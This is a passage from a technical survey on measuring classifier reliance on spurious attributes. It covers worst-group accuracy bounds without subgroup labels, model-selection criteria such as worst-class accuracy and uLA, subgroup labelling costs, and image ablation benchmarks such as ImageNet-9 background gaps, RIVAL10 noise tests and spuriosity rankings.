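*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong et al., 2024) presents a tool that checks a hypothesis across a whole text dataset. The user enters a criterion such as "Muslim", and a language model labels each comment by whether it fits. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that refer only to Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Someone still has to supply the criterion, and the tool's labelling errors affect the measured accuracy. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the labelling work by asking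 a person to label only the examples whose slice membership is most uncertain. On toxic comments, its accuracy was close to that obtained with all the slice labels.

Few of these methods have been put through a test like the one by Johnson and colleagues. *HiBug2* (2025), for example, reports that all four participants in a user study preferred it to its predecessor, but the study did not check whether their conclusions were true. Language guidance also depends on what the vision-language model can recognise and describe. The model can name a chest drain or snow, but it may not be able to name a faint trace left by one hospital's scanner.

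## How can worst-group performance be estimated without subgroup labels?

Even a developer who can't name the attribute behind a model's errors can limit how badly a hidden subgroup does, because a subgroup can't contain more errors than the whole test set. If the model misclassifies a share e of the test set and a subgroup makes up a share s of it, then

accuracy in the subgroup ≥ 1 − e/s

A model with 97% average accuracy makes 30 errors on 1,000 examples. A 5% subgroup has 50 members, so even if all 30 errors fall in it, the model's accuracy on that subgroup is 40%. A 1% subgroup has only ten members, so the model could get every one of them wrong. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy on a 1% subgroup requires an average accuracy of 99.9%.

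The bound is usually far below the actual worst-group accuracy. The smallest subgroup is about 1% of the training set in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. For a subgroup of that size, the average accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ERM give a bound of zero on all three benchmarks, but the worst-group accuracies were between 41% and 66%.

Class labels tighten the bound somewhat. A subgroup belongs to a single class, so only the errors in that class can fall in the subgroup. If 12 of the 30 errors are in the class that contains the 50-member subgroup, accuracy in the subgroup is at least 1 − 12/50 = 76%.

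### Subgroups defined by chosen variables

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study a more general version of this bound. They define W_α as the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, and show that

W_α = min_η { η + (1/α) E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }

Z is the set of variables the developer chooses to define subpopulations, and μ(Z) is the model's expected loss at a given value of Z. In finance, this formula is called conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. The best η is the loss threshold that separates those cases from the rest.

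Suppose Z includes the whole input and its label, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Setting η to 0 then gives e/α, and setting η to 1 gives 1. W_α is the smaller of these two values, which is the same as the error bound. The bound is loose because its worst subpopulation is a collection of the model's errors, which may have nothing else in common.

A narrower choice of Z excludes such collections. Suppose a model has a 3% error rate on X-rays from 20 hospitals, each of which supplied 5% of the images, and a 10% error rate at the worst hospital. The model's accuracy on the worst 5% of the data is 90% if only the hospital can define a subpopulation, but 40% if any collection of images counts.

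The tighter bound covers only subpopulations defined by Z. If chest drains are equally common at all 20 hospitals, performance on patients without drains could still be worse than the bound. Adding variables to Z covers more subgroups but loosens the bound again. If Z is the image and the image fully determines the label, the bound is in principle the same as the original.

Estimating W_α is difficult because each example reveals only its own loss, never the expected loss μ(Z). Li and colleagues use the following procedure.

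1. Divide the labelled data into several parts. On all but one, train a regression model to predict the classifier's loss from Z.
2. In the remaining part, select the share α of examples with the highest predicted loss, and average their predictions.
3. Add the average difference between the actual and predicted losses of the selected examples.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn and average the results.

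Apart from small differences in where the cut-off falls, steps 2 and 3 add up to the average actual loss of the selected examples. The estimate is therefore roughly the loss of one real subpopulation, and the worst subpopulation may have a higher loss. If the regression model predicts poorly where the errors are, the classifier will look safer than it is.

The main test used satellite images with 62 categories of land use. Four classifiers were each about 60% accurate on images taken up to 2013. Average loss favoured a DenseNet trained with IRM (2.44, against 2.78 for a model based on CLIP), but the worst-case estimate, with Z made up of metadata such as location and cloud cover, favoured the CLIP model. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate, at 56% overall and 38% in Africa. The other three scored 51% to 53% overall and 31% to 33% in Africa.

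This is only one successful choice among four models, and the chosen model was also pretrained on much more varied data. The loss was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In Africa, the other models' losses were 45% to 82% higher than the CLIP model's, although their accuracies were only five to seven percentage points lower. The estimate may therefore have reflected overconfidence as much as poor performance on particular subgroups.

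In a second test, Li and colleagues compared four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,788 patients. Z included every recorded feature. The simplest model, linear regression, did about as well as the others at every subpopulation size, so it is an adequate choice among the four. But for the worst 5% of patients, the squared error was up to six times the average, which is a reason to hesitate before using any of the models.

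### Accuracy within inferred groups

Another approach is to treat inferred groups as the true subgroups and report the lowest accuracy among them. Garg and colleagues call this figure pseudo-worst-group accuracy and use it to decide how deep their neural classification trees should be. With two classes, the first split produces four branches, and it is the lowest validation accuracy among the four. They use the same four groups for deeper trees so that the groups don't become too small.

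They accept a deeper tree only if its score is no more than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) below the best score so far, where p is that best score and n is the number of images in the worst group. If p is 85% and n is 100, the tolerance is seven percentage points.

Garg and colleagues report that the score closely tracked true worst-group accuracy across their benchmarks, although the two measure different things. All images in a branch get the same predicted class, so the accuracy of a branch that predicts "landbird" is the share of its images that show landbirds. True subgroup accuracy is the share of images in a subgroup, such as waterbirds on land, that the model classifies correctly.

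A model might label 1,000 validation images purely by background and send them all to easy branches. If the classes are the same size and the background matches the bird in 95% of each, the easy landbird branch contains 475 landbirds and 25 waterbirds, all on land. Its accuracy is 95%, although the model gets every waterbird on land wrong. If half of each class were on each background, the branch would contain 250 images of each kind of bird and its accuracy would be 50%. That would still overestimate the worst-group accuracy, which is 0%, but it would clearly indicate a problem.

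The Waterbirds validation set is balanced by the spurious attribute, and in the five-colour version of MNIST the validation colours are unrelated to the class. These two benchmarks therefore favour the score. A developer whose subgroups are hidden cannot balance the validation set by the attribute.

Garg and colleagues add that the score can fall faster than true worst-group accuracy as the tree grows, in which case training stops too early.

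*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the worst cluster's loss is a safe estimate of worst-group loss. If a true subgroup consists entirely of whole clusters, its loss is a weighted average of their losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst cluster. The paper's measurements show that demographic groups don't meet this condition. In seven clusters of skin-lesion photographs, the share of men ranged from 39% to 70%, so every cluster included both men and women.

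Training on these clusters still helped. With the best training method tested, the lowest AUC among the demographic groups averaged 0.869 when the method used clusters and 0.851 when it used demographic labels. Clusters can therefore be useful for training even when they can't be used to estimate a particular subgroup's performance.

Such estimates can be too high or too low. If a cluster contains 30 minority examples with 40% accuracy and 70 majority examples with 95% accuracy, its overall accuracy is 78.5%, far above the minority's. Grouping examples by mistakes makes the estimate too low. JTT's error set contains only misclassified examples, so its accuracy is zero whatever the accuracy of the hidden subgroup.

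### Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy

Choosing between models is easier than estimating how well each one performs, because a biased score can still rank them correctly. Many methods, including JTT as introduced in *Just Train Twice* (2021), train without subgroup labels but need them to choose a model.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and then trained the best one with three random seeds. When they had no subgroup labels for validation, they chose the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, meaning the lowest accuracy on any single class. Measuring this requires only class labels.

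Choosing this way lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average, compared with using subgroup labels for validation. Earlier studies had found losses of more than 20 points when they chose by average accuracy. A small loss can also mean that a method gained little from the labels. On Waterbirds, for example, JTT scored 71.2% without subgroup labels and 72.0% when the choice was based on worst-group accuracy on the test set.

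Subgroup labels for training mattered more. Training with extra weight on small subgroups gave a score of 86.9% on Waterbirds, while training with extra weight on small classes, the closest substitute without subgroup labels, gave 71.9%. The 86.9% score also benefits from choosing settings on the test set.

Yang and colleagues also compared rules for when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the best possible stopping point.

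| Stop at the highest | 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| ROC AUC | 6.7 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Average accuracy | 10.2 | 7.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 8.2 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 rules on 10 of the 12 datasets. Its success on CheXpert, however, comes mainly from class imbalance and has little to do with spurious correlation. One class makes up about 90% of the data, and the subgroups combine a diagnosis with race and sex, which are almost unrelated to the diagnosis. A model that does badly on the rare class therefore does badly on all of that class's subgroups, which worst-class accuracy easily detects.

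Selection by worst-class accuracy can fail completely when the classes are equally difficult and the attribute causes the errors. In the earlier two-feature model, the classes are symmetric, so worst-class accuracy equals average accuracy. A developer using it would choose the 2:1 rule (94.2%) over the core-only rule (84.1%), even though the 2:1 rule misclassifies most of the minority.

On a validation set with equal numbers from each subgroup, the 2:1 rule's worst-class accuracy would be only 53.9%, and the developer would choose correctly. Waterbirds has a balanced validation set, which probably explains much of the good result there. CXRMultisite is closer to what a developer would face. It draws 90% of its pneumonia patients from one hospital and 90% of healthy patients from another, and its validation set is a random sample with the same correlation. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy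 led to larger losses there than on any other dataset and was barely better than selecting by average accuracy, although the losses varied widely between models.

The study also trained models to minimise conditional value at risk over individual examples. Their worst-group accuracy averaged 57.8% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM. One likely reason is that mislabelled and ambiguous examples also have high losses.

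Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct, and pseudo-worst-group accuracy measures the same thing within each branch. Comparing models by pseudo-worst-group accuracy could therefore favour the one with lower worst-group accuracy, particularly if the validation set contains few minority examples.

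### Selection with no subgroup information

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), which replaces the missing attribute with the predictions of a deliberately biased model.

1. Pretrain a network on the images without labels, for example by teaching it to recognise altered copies of the same image.
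2. Freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its representations. This simple classifier tends to rely on the spurious attribute.
3. Starting from the pretrained network, train the final model. During training, add η log P(y | b) to its score for each class y, where b is the biased classifier's prediction, P(y | b) is how often that prediction goes with label y, and η is a setting. The final model then has less reason to learn what the biased classifier already predicts.
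4. Divide the validation examples into cells by true label and biased prediction. Choose the model with the highest average accuracy across the cells or, if there are few classes, the highest accuracy in its worst cell.

With K classes, the average in step 4 is

(1/K²) Σ_y Σ_b accuracy(examples with label y and biased prediction b)

In the Waterbirds dataset, the cell of waterbirds that the biased classifier labels as landbirds should contain mostly waterbirds on land. Each cell has equal weight, regardless of its size.

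Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the score on a version of CIFAR10 in which the type of image corruption matches the class in 99% of the training images. Across many combinations of settings, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with true accuracy averaged over the subgroups. The correlation was 0.69 when the biased network was trained entirely on the labels, though the 95% intervals for the two correlations overlap slightly. A network trained this way can fit all the training data and may learn the core features too. If it classified every validation example correctly, the cells for its mistakes would be empty, and the score would be ordinary class-balanced accuracy. The test shows that the score ranks models well on this dataset, but its value may still differ from the true accuracy.

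Without any subgroup labels, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. A related method that used validation subgroup labels reached 90.5% and 88.1%. The CelebA result is stronger evidence because its validation set isn't balanced by gender, but it also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

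All of this assumes that the data contain some members of every subgroup. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested what happens when some subgroups are missing, using photographs of a robot arm holding an object. The task is to name the object's shape, and the attribute is its colour. Each shape appears in only some of the six colours in the training and validation sets, but in all six in the test set. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over all combinations of shape and colour.

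| Colours seen per shape | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of combinations seen | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| ERM | 31.9 | 47.7 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| Group DRO | 31.2 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 82.2 |
| JTT | 31.9 | 48.9 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| uLA | 59.6 | 80.5 | 91.1 | 98.1 |

ERM, group DRO and JTT scored about the same as a model that gets every familiar combination right and every new one wrong. Even true subgroup labels didn't help group DRO, because the training data had no examples of the missing combinations to reweight. Assuming uLA got all the familiar combinations right, it got about 39% of the new ones right when it had seen two colours per shape, and about 88% when it had seen five.

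Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute this gain to the pretraining without labels. The biased classifier was a poor substitute for colour in this test, since logit adjustment with the true colours did much better. The validation score also can't have measured accuracy on the new combinations, because the validation set contained none of them. Reweighting or regrouping a validation set can't add examples of a subgroup that is missing from it.

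### What it costs to label a sample

Once there is a candidate attribute, the most direct solution is to label some examples for it. Finding 50 members of a 1% subgroup requires labeling about 5,000 randomly chosen examples on average, or about 6,250 for a 95% chance of finding at least 50. As calculated earlier, an accuracy estimate from 50 members is uncertain by about 14 points either way if the true accuracy is 60%. Reducing that to five points would take about 380 members, which means labeling about 38,000 examples.

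*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports imprecise estimates even for patient subgroups that hospitals had recorded, because the samples were small and included few cases of the predicted outcome. When subgroups are hidden, small samples can also make model selection unreliable, as Delzer and Bender found when they had only two validation images per minority subgroup.

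Existing class labels can reduce the number of images that need subgroup labels. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set but 5% of its waterbirds. At these rates, finding 50 of them would take about 4,300 labels when sampling at random from all the images, but about 1,000 when sampling at random from the waterbirds. The estimate of performance on this subgroup stays unbiased because every waterbird on land has the same chance of selection.

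Other ways of targeting the search can also save labels, but they may bias the estimate. Suppose a model makes 300 errors on 10,000 images and correctly classifies 60 of the 100 members of a hidden subgroup. Labelling only the 300 errors would find the 40 misclassified members and give an estimated accuracy of zero. Also labelling a random fifth of the 9,700 correctly classified images should add about 12 members, which raises the raw accuracy to 12/52 = 23%. But each of those 12 represents five correctly classified members, so the corrected estimate is 60/(60 + 40) = 60%.

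This design takes 2,240 labels and estimates accuracy on these 10,000 images with a standard error of about six points. Simple random sampling would need about 3,850 labels for the same precision. The saving is modest because the 12 correctly classified members limit the precision, no matter how many errors the developer labels.

The correction works only if every image has a known chance of selection greater than zero. A search that returns the 500 images most similar to "a chest X-ray with a drain" gives all other images no chance of selection. It will tend to find conspicuous drains, and a model may respond differently to faint ones. Labelling a small random sample of the remaining images would show whether the search missed many drains.

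A classifier trained on a few examples with subgroup labels can also label the rest. *BARACK* (2022) uses such predicted labels for robust training. Its guarantee includes an extra loss term that grows with r/q, where r is an upper bound on the fraction of predicted labels that are wrong and q is the smallest subgroup's share of the data. This has the same form as the error bound e/s. If 1% of the predicted labels are wrong and the subgroup is 1% of the data, there are as many wrong labels as subgroup members, so a classifier with 99% accuracy may be useless for finding the subgroup.

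Synthetic examples can also enlarge a small sample. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that small real test sets can badly overestimate or underestimate subgroup performance by chance, and that in the worst case, estimates from synthetic data were closer to the truth. But the developer must already know which subgroup to generate, and the generator must reproduce the features that make the subgroup difficult for the model. Checking whether it does also requires real, labelled members of the subgroup.

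## How do image ablation tests measure reliance on backgrounds and other attributes?

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular attribute can edit existing images instead of searching for rare ones or generating new ones. In an ablation test, they keep the object, remove or replace the attribute, and count how many predictions change. For example, they can paste land behind every waterbird in a test set without recording which of the original photographs already showed land. The developer must still name the attribute and locate it in each image, usually with a mask that marks its pixels.

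Most published tests report only accuracy before and after the edit, which can hide part of the effect. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly before the edit and 850 after it. The edit may have made 50 correct predictions wrong, or it may have made 120 wrong and corrected 70 others. Accuracy falls by five percentage points either way, but 50 predictions changed between correct and incorrect in the first case and 190 in the second.

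### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9, a widely used set of image ablation tests. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, with 450 test images in each. A program traced the outline of each object, and the team manually removed test images with very bad outlines. They then made seven altered versions of the images.

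| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Original |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of background | Original |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Original |
| Only-FG | Original | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Original | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

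Their main measure is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images both contain damage from editing, such as rough edges and traces of the old background around the object, so its effect largely cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Subtracting Mixed-Rand accuracy from accuracy on the original photographs would include the effect of this damage, because the originals are unedited.

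Two ResNet-50 networks show how much the Mixed-Same control matters. One was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other on only the nine broad ones. Their accuracy fell by almost the same amount from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand, 19.9 and 20.7 points. But their background gaps, the drops from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, were 6.0 and 14.3 points, because the 1,000-class network had already lost 13.9 points on Mixed-Same.

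Editing damage may not account for all of that 13.9-point loss. The classes are so broad that a jungle counts as a same-class background for a penguin, so a network that uses finer differences between habitats could also lose accuracy on such images. This effect is probably small, since training on 144 finer classes instead of nine reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain most of the difference between the two kinds of network. The gap is also slightly too small because, if Mixed-Rand draws equally from all nine classes, one background in nine still matches the object. A gap of 14.3 points would then imply a difference of about 16 points between matching and non-matching backgrounds.

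Across the networks tested in 2020, the gap was about 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of images correctly, while guessing would get 11% right. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, but they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone.

Two other figures from the paper need more caution. Xiao and colleagues found, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background that made a network predict the background's class, but they had many backgrounds to try. If each of the 3,600 test backgrounds from the other eight classes had an independent 0.1% chance of fooling the network, about 97% of objects would have at least one that did. They also estimated that 35% of images need their background to be classified correctly, by counting the images that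 a network got right in the original but wrong in Mixed-Rand. This count has no control using backgrounds from the same class, so it includes failures caused by the editing.

### Background gaps in newer models

Newer models still have substantial gaps. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that transformers with advanced pretraining, such as DINOv2, had larger gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, iFAM, which finds the object and masks the rest of the image, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points.

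*LeVLJEPA* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the representations of three image encoders that had learned from pictures and captions. The table compares them with the two ResNet-50s. All figures are in per cent or percentage points, and the last two columns are differences between the reported accuracies.

| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original − Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
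| ResNet-50, 1,000 classes (2020) | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, nine classes (2020) | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| InfoNCE (2026) | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP (2026) | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA (2026) | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 17.2 | 11.3 |

The paper reports that its own encoder, LeVLJEPA, lost the least accuracy relative to the original photographs. SigLIP had a slightly smaller background gap, but the difference is about eight of the 4,050 test images, which is too small to rank the two. All three gaps are close to those of the ResNets trained on nine classes in 2020. This comparison is fairer than the one with the 1,000-class network because both sets of classifiers learned from the original nine-class images.

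### Adding noise to part of the image

Researchers can also leave the background in place and add random noise to it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Annotators outlined the objects and 18 attributes, such as beaks, horns and wheels. The test makes two noisy copies of each image x:

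x_fg = clip(x + n ⊙ m)

x_bg = clip(x + n ⊙ (1 − m))

The mask m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, n is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Clipping keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object and a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

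where ā is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible with that average, and it corrects for differences in general resistance to noise. Suppose one model scores 95% with a noisy background and 85% with a noisy object, while another scores 60% and 40%. The second model has the larger gap, but its RFS is only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the first.

Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise levels and ten random draws per image. ResNets that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network, had the lowest RFS, meaning they relied relatively more on the background. Contrastive training, which CLIP uses, also tended to lower RFS. Reliance on the background also varied by class. Noise on the background often hurt ship recognition more than noise on the ship did, apparently because the models relied on water.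 Heatmaps did not reveal the differences between models, since they overlapped with the objects to a similar degree even where RFS differed widely.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the noise test to all 1,000 ImageNet classes without having people outline the object in every image. For each class, they selected the five units in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer that best predicted the class. Workers looked at the images that activated each unit most and judged whether it responded to the object itself (core) or to a separate object or the background (spurious). They labelled 630 of the 5,000 class–unit pairs as spurious and found at least one spurious unit for 357 classes. The labels depend on the class, so a unit that responds to mountains is spurious for "ski" but core for "volcano".

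The units' activations also serve as soft masks. If c̃ is the slightly enlarged mask of the core features and z is standard normal noise, the test images are

x* = x + σ(z ⊙ (1 − c̃)) for core accuracy

x* = x + σ(z ⊙ c̃) for spurious accuracy

with σ = 0.25. Core accuracy is therefore the accuracy that survives when noise covers everything except the core features. Singla and colleagues combined the two accuracies into relative core sensitivity, which has the same form as RFS. Among 42 models, it averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Two networks with almost equal accuracy on ordinary images, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, differed by 9.2 points in core accuracy.

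The result for transformers may depend on the amount of noise. In RIVAL10, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets when there was little noise, but their RFS rose as the noise increased, while the RFS of ResNets hardly changed. A σ of 0.25 is close to the second-lowest of the seven RIVAL10 levels. Noise also leaves much of the background recognisable. A noisy lake is still blue, so a model could rely on the lake and still pass the test.

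Greying out a region removes it more thoroughly. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced whole backgrounds with grey, adversarially trained ResNets and networks trained with SimCLR, another contrastive method, lost the most accuracy. They then trained new linear classifiers on the greyed images. These classifiers reached high accuracy only with the transformers' representations, so adapting the classifier to grey backgrounds was not enough for the ResNets. The grey area seems to have disturbed how these networks represented the object itself. The RIVAL10 masks also make it possible to grey out a single named part, such as a beak or a wheel.

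### Ranking unedited images

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, object that noise and other corruptions take a model outside the kind of images it learned from. Their alternative uses only natural photographs and ranks those of each class by how strongly they show its spurious attributes:

spuriosity(x) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i in S} (r_i(x) − μ_i)/σ_i

S is the set of units that people labelled as spurious for the class, r_i(x) is the activation of unit i on image x, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. For otters, the top-ranked images show rippling water and the bottom-ranked images show otters on land. People can therefore use a ranking to find a minority subgroup that nobody has labelled.

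The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. All 89 models tested on the 357 classes had gaps between 10 and 30 points. The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between models. The classes with large gaps tended to be the same across models (average correlation 0.69). Wang and colleagues conclude that training data matter far more than the training method.

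That conclusion is plausible, but the design would favour it even if the models shared no bias. Every model saw the same 20 photographs of a class. If a few of the ten lowest-ranked were blurred, all 89 models would probably do worse on them, and the class would appear to have a large gap. Photographs without the attribute may also differ in other ways. An otter on land may be farther away or partly hidden by grass.

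In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning the models were more accurate without the attribute. For "car wheel", they were 54.2 points less accurate on the photographs that most clearly showed the body of a car. Their answers may still have been correct, since a photograph of a whole car also fits the label "car". Among the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked. A label error can therefore look like a harmful spurious attribute.

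CLIP's apparent reliance on spurious attributes depends on the test. With noise outside the core features, CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of the 42 models. In the ranking test, CLIP did better on images without spurious attributes than its accuracy on images with them would predict, although the paper's introduction describes it as the most biased model. Noise around an object may disturb CLIP for reasons unrelated to the attributes that the workers labelled.

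### Inserting a cue

Some attributes are easier to add than to remove. ImageNet-W adds a watermark to ImageNet photographs to test whether models rely on it. *MiMu* (2025) describes similar tests that add words such as "Copyright" to ImageNet-9 images and web addresses to images from 200 ImageNet classes. The models in these tests learned from natural data, so any reliance on watermarks comes from their ordinary training. Adebayo and colleagues instead planted the signal in the training data for their tests of explanations.

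Planting a signal in the training data helps check whether a test works. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five diagnoses. During training, each chest X-ray had a 90% chance of receiving symbols. If it did, there was a 90% chance that they matched its true diagnoses and a 10% chance that they were the symbols of the diagnoses it did not have. A symbol therefore had an 81% chance of appearing on an X-ray with its diagnosis and a 9% chance of appearing on one without it. For each diagnosis, one test set had the symbol on all positive images and another had it on all negative images. A model that relies on the symbol should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second.

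Testing in both directions also distinguishes reliance on an attribute from the effect of covering the object. A large watermark may lower accuracy simply because it hides part of the image the model needs. If the model relies on the watermark, adding it should shift predictions towards the class it accompanied in training and raise accuracy on that class.

### Recognition at growing distance from the usual context

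Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand give only two points of comparison. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects on backgrounds that ranged from closely related to completely unrelated. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a generative model under human supervision, and inserted objects from 918 classes.

To measure how far an object is from a background, they compared the inserted object's class with the class of the object that had originally been there. The last layer of a classifier has a vector of weights u_i for each class i, and classes that look alike tend to have similar vectors. The dissimilarity of two classes is

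D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j)/(‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

Bersch and colleagues standardised these values for each of ten networks and averaged them.

In all 35 models tested, including CLIP, accuracy fell steadily with distance, dropping 9 to 19 points from the most similar to the most dissimilar pairs. Since every image in this comparison has an inserted object, editing damage alone can't explain the trend. The trend also remained after the team controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 images, for visible edges. They could not fully rule out that dissimilar pairs also match less well in appearance, for example in lighting.

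The distances came from classifiers like those under test, which could have affected the result. Distances based on separately pretrained networks gave the same decline, but distances based on text or on a dictionary of word meanings gave different curves. The decline therefore applies to classes that look different to a classifier, which do not always differ in meaning. It is also an average across backgrounds. Accuracy fell with distance on most of them, particularly nature scenes, but rose on a smaller set that more often showed human surroundings.

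Six representative models still identified the missing object's class in 13.3% of background-only images from this set, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. One transformer misclassified some images even though many patches still favoured the correct class, which was among its top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. A changed prediction therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to detect the object.

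### What does a drop in accuracy prove?

A drop in accuracy shows that the edit affected the model, but the edit always changes more than the attribute. For example, it may replace the background with black or grey, which rarely fills large areas of natural photographs. The models tested by Bersch and colleagues were 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate on plain backgrounds than on the originals, and this drop reflects both the lost context and the unnatural look of the images. Using two different replacements helps separate these effects, though only partly. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each Mixed-Same image with a Mixed-Rand image that has the same object in the same place, and uses the Only-FG version as a second reference. An effect that appears with both references is less likely to come from one particular background.

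Another useful check is to run a test on models that should differ in how much they rely on backgrounds. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) trains six types of network on each of four versions of ImageNet-9, including Mixed-Rand and Only-FG. A valid test should give networks trained on random backgrounds lower reliance scores than networks trained on the original images. In experiments from 2020, training on Mixed-Rand did make accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand nearly identical.

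Removing an object can leave information about it behind. A black silhouette still shows the object's shape, and even a rectangle shows its size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects without backgrounds and tested it on backgrounds without objects. It scored about 23%, twice the 11% expected from guessing, apparently by using the size of the hole. Filling the hole with a generative model hides the outline but may introduce new evidence. Xiao and colleagues avoided this method because the generative model might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

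An unchanged prediction is also ambiguous, because attributes can substitute for one another. Suppose a model labels a bird as a waterbird whenever it detects either water or reeds. In a photograph with both, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both changes it. Testing one attribute at a time would suggest that the model relies on neither. The same can happen with parts of an object. In RIVAL10, a linear classifier given only the list of 18 attributes was right 93.3% of the time. Many of these attributes overlap, so greying out an animal's ears may have little effect if its long snout is still visible.

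Even a clean measurement of reliance doesn't show that the reliance is harmful. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning match. The flame isn't part of the match, but it can be so bright that it hides the match, and then it is the best available evidence that a match is there. People also use the surroundings to recognise a blurred object. Whether a model should rely on such cues depends on where it will be used. A background gap of ten points matters little if nearly every future image will have the usual background, but it matters a great deal if many images will come from a hospital or a new region where the backgrounds are different.

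### Retraining without the attribute

Removing an attribute at test time measures whether an existing model uses it, while removing it before training measures how well a model can do without it. Khani and Liang (2020) made both comparisons in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

In one experiment, Khani and Liang trained a small network on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to detect lipstick. The network also received a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings. Its accuracy was 83.5%, but this fell to 66.7% when a prediction counted as correct only if it was right for both values of the earrings input. A network trained without that input reached 82.5%. The first network therefore relied heavily on the input, even though a new network could reach nearly the same accuracy from the photographs alone. The photographs still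 showed the earrings, so the experiment removed only the separate record of them.

The small average loss concealed much larger changes in the subgroups.

| Subgroup | Share, % | Accuracy with the earrings input, % | Accuracy without it, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |

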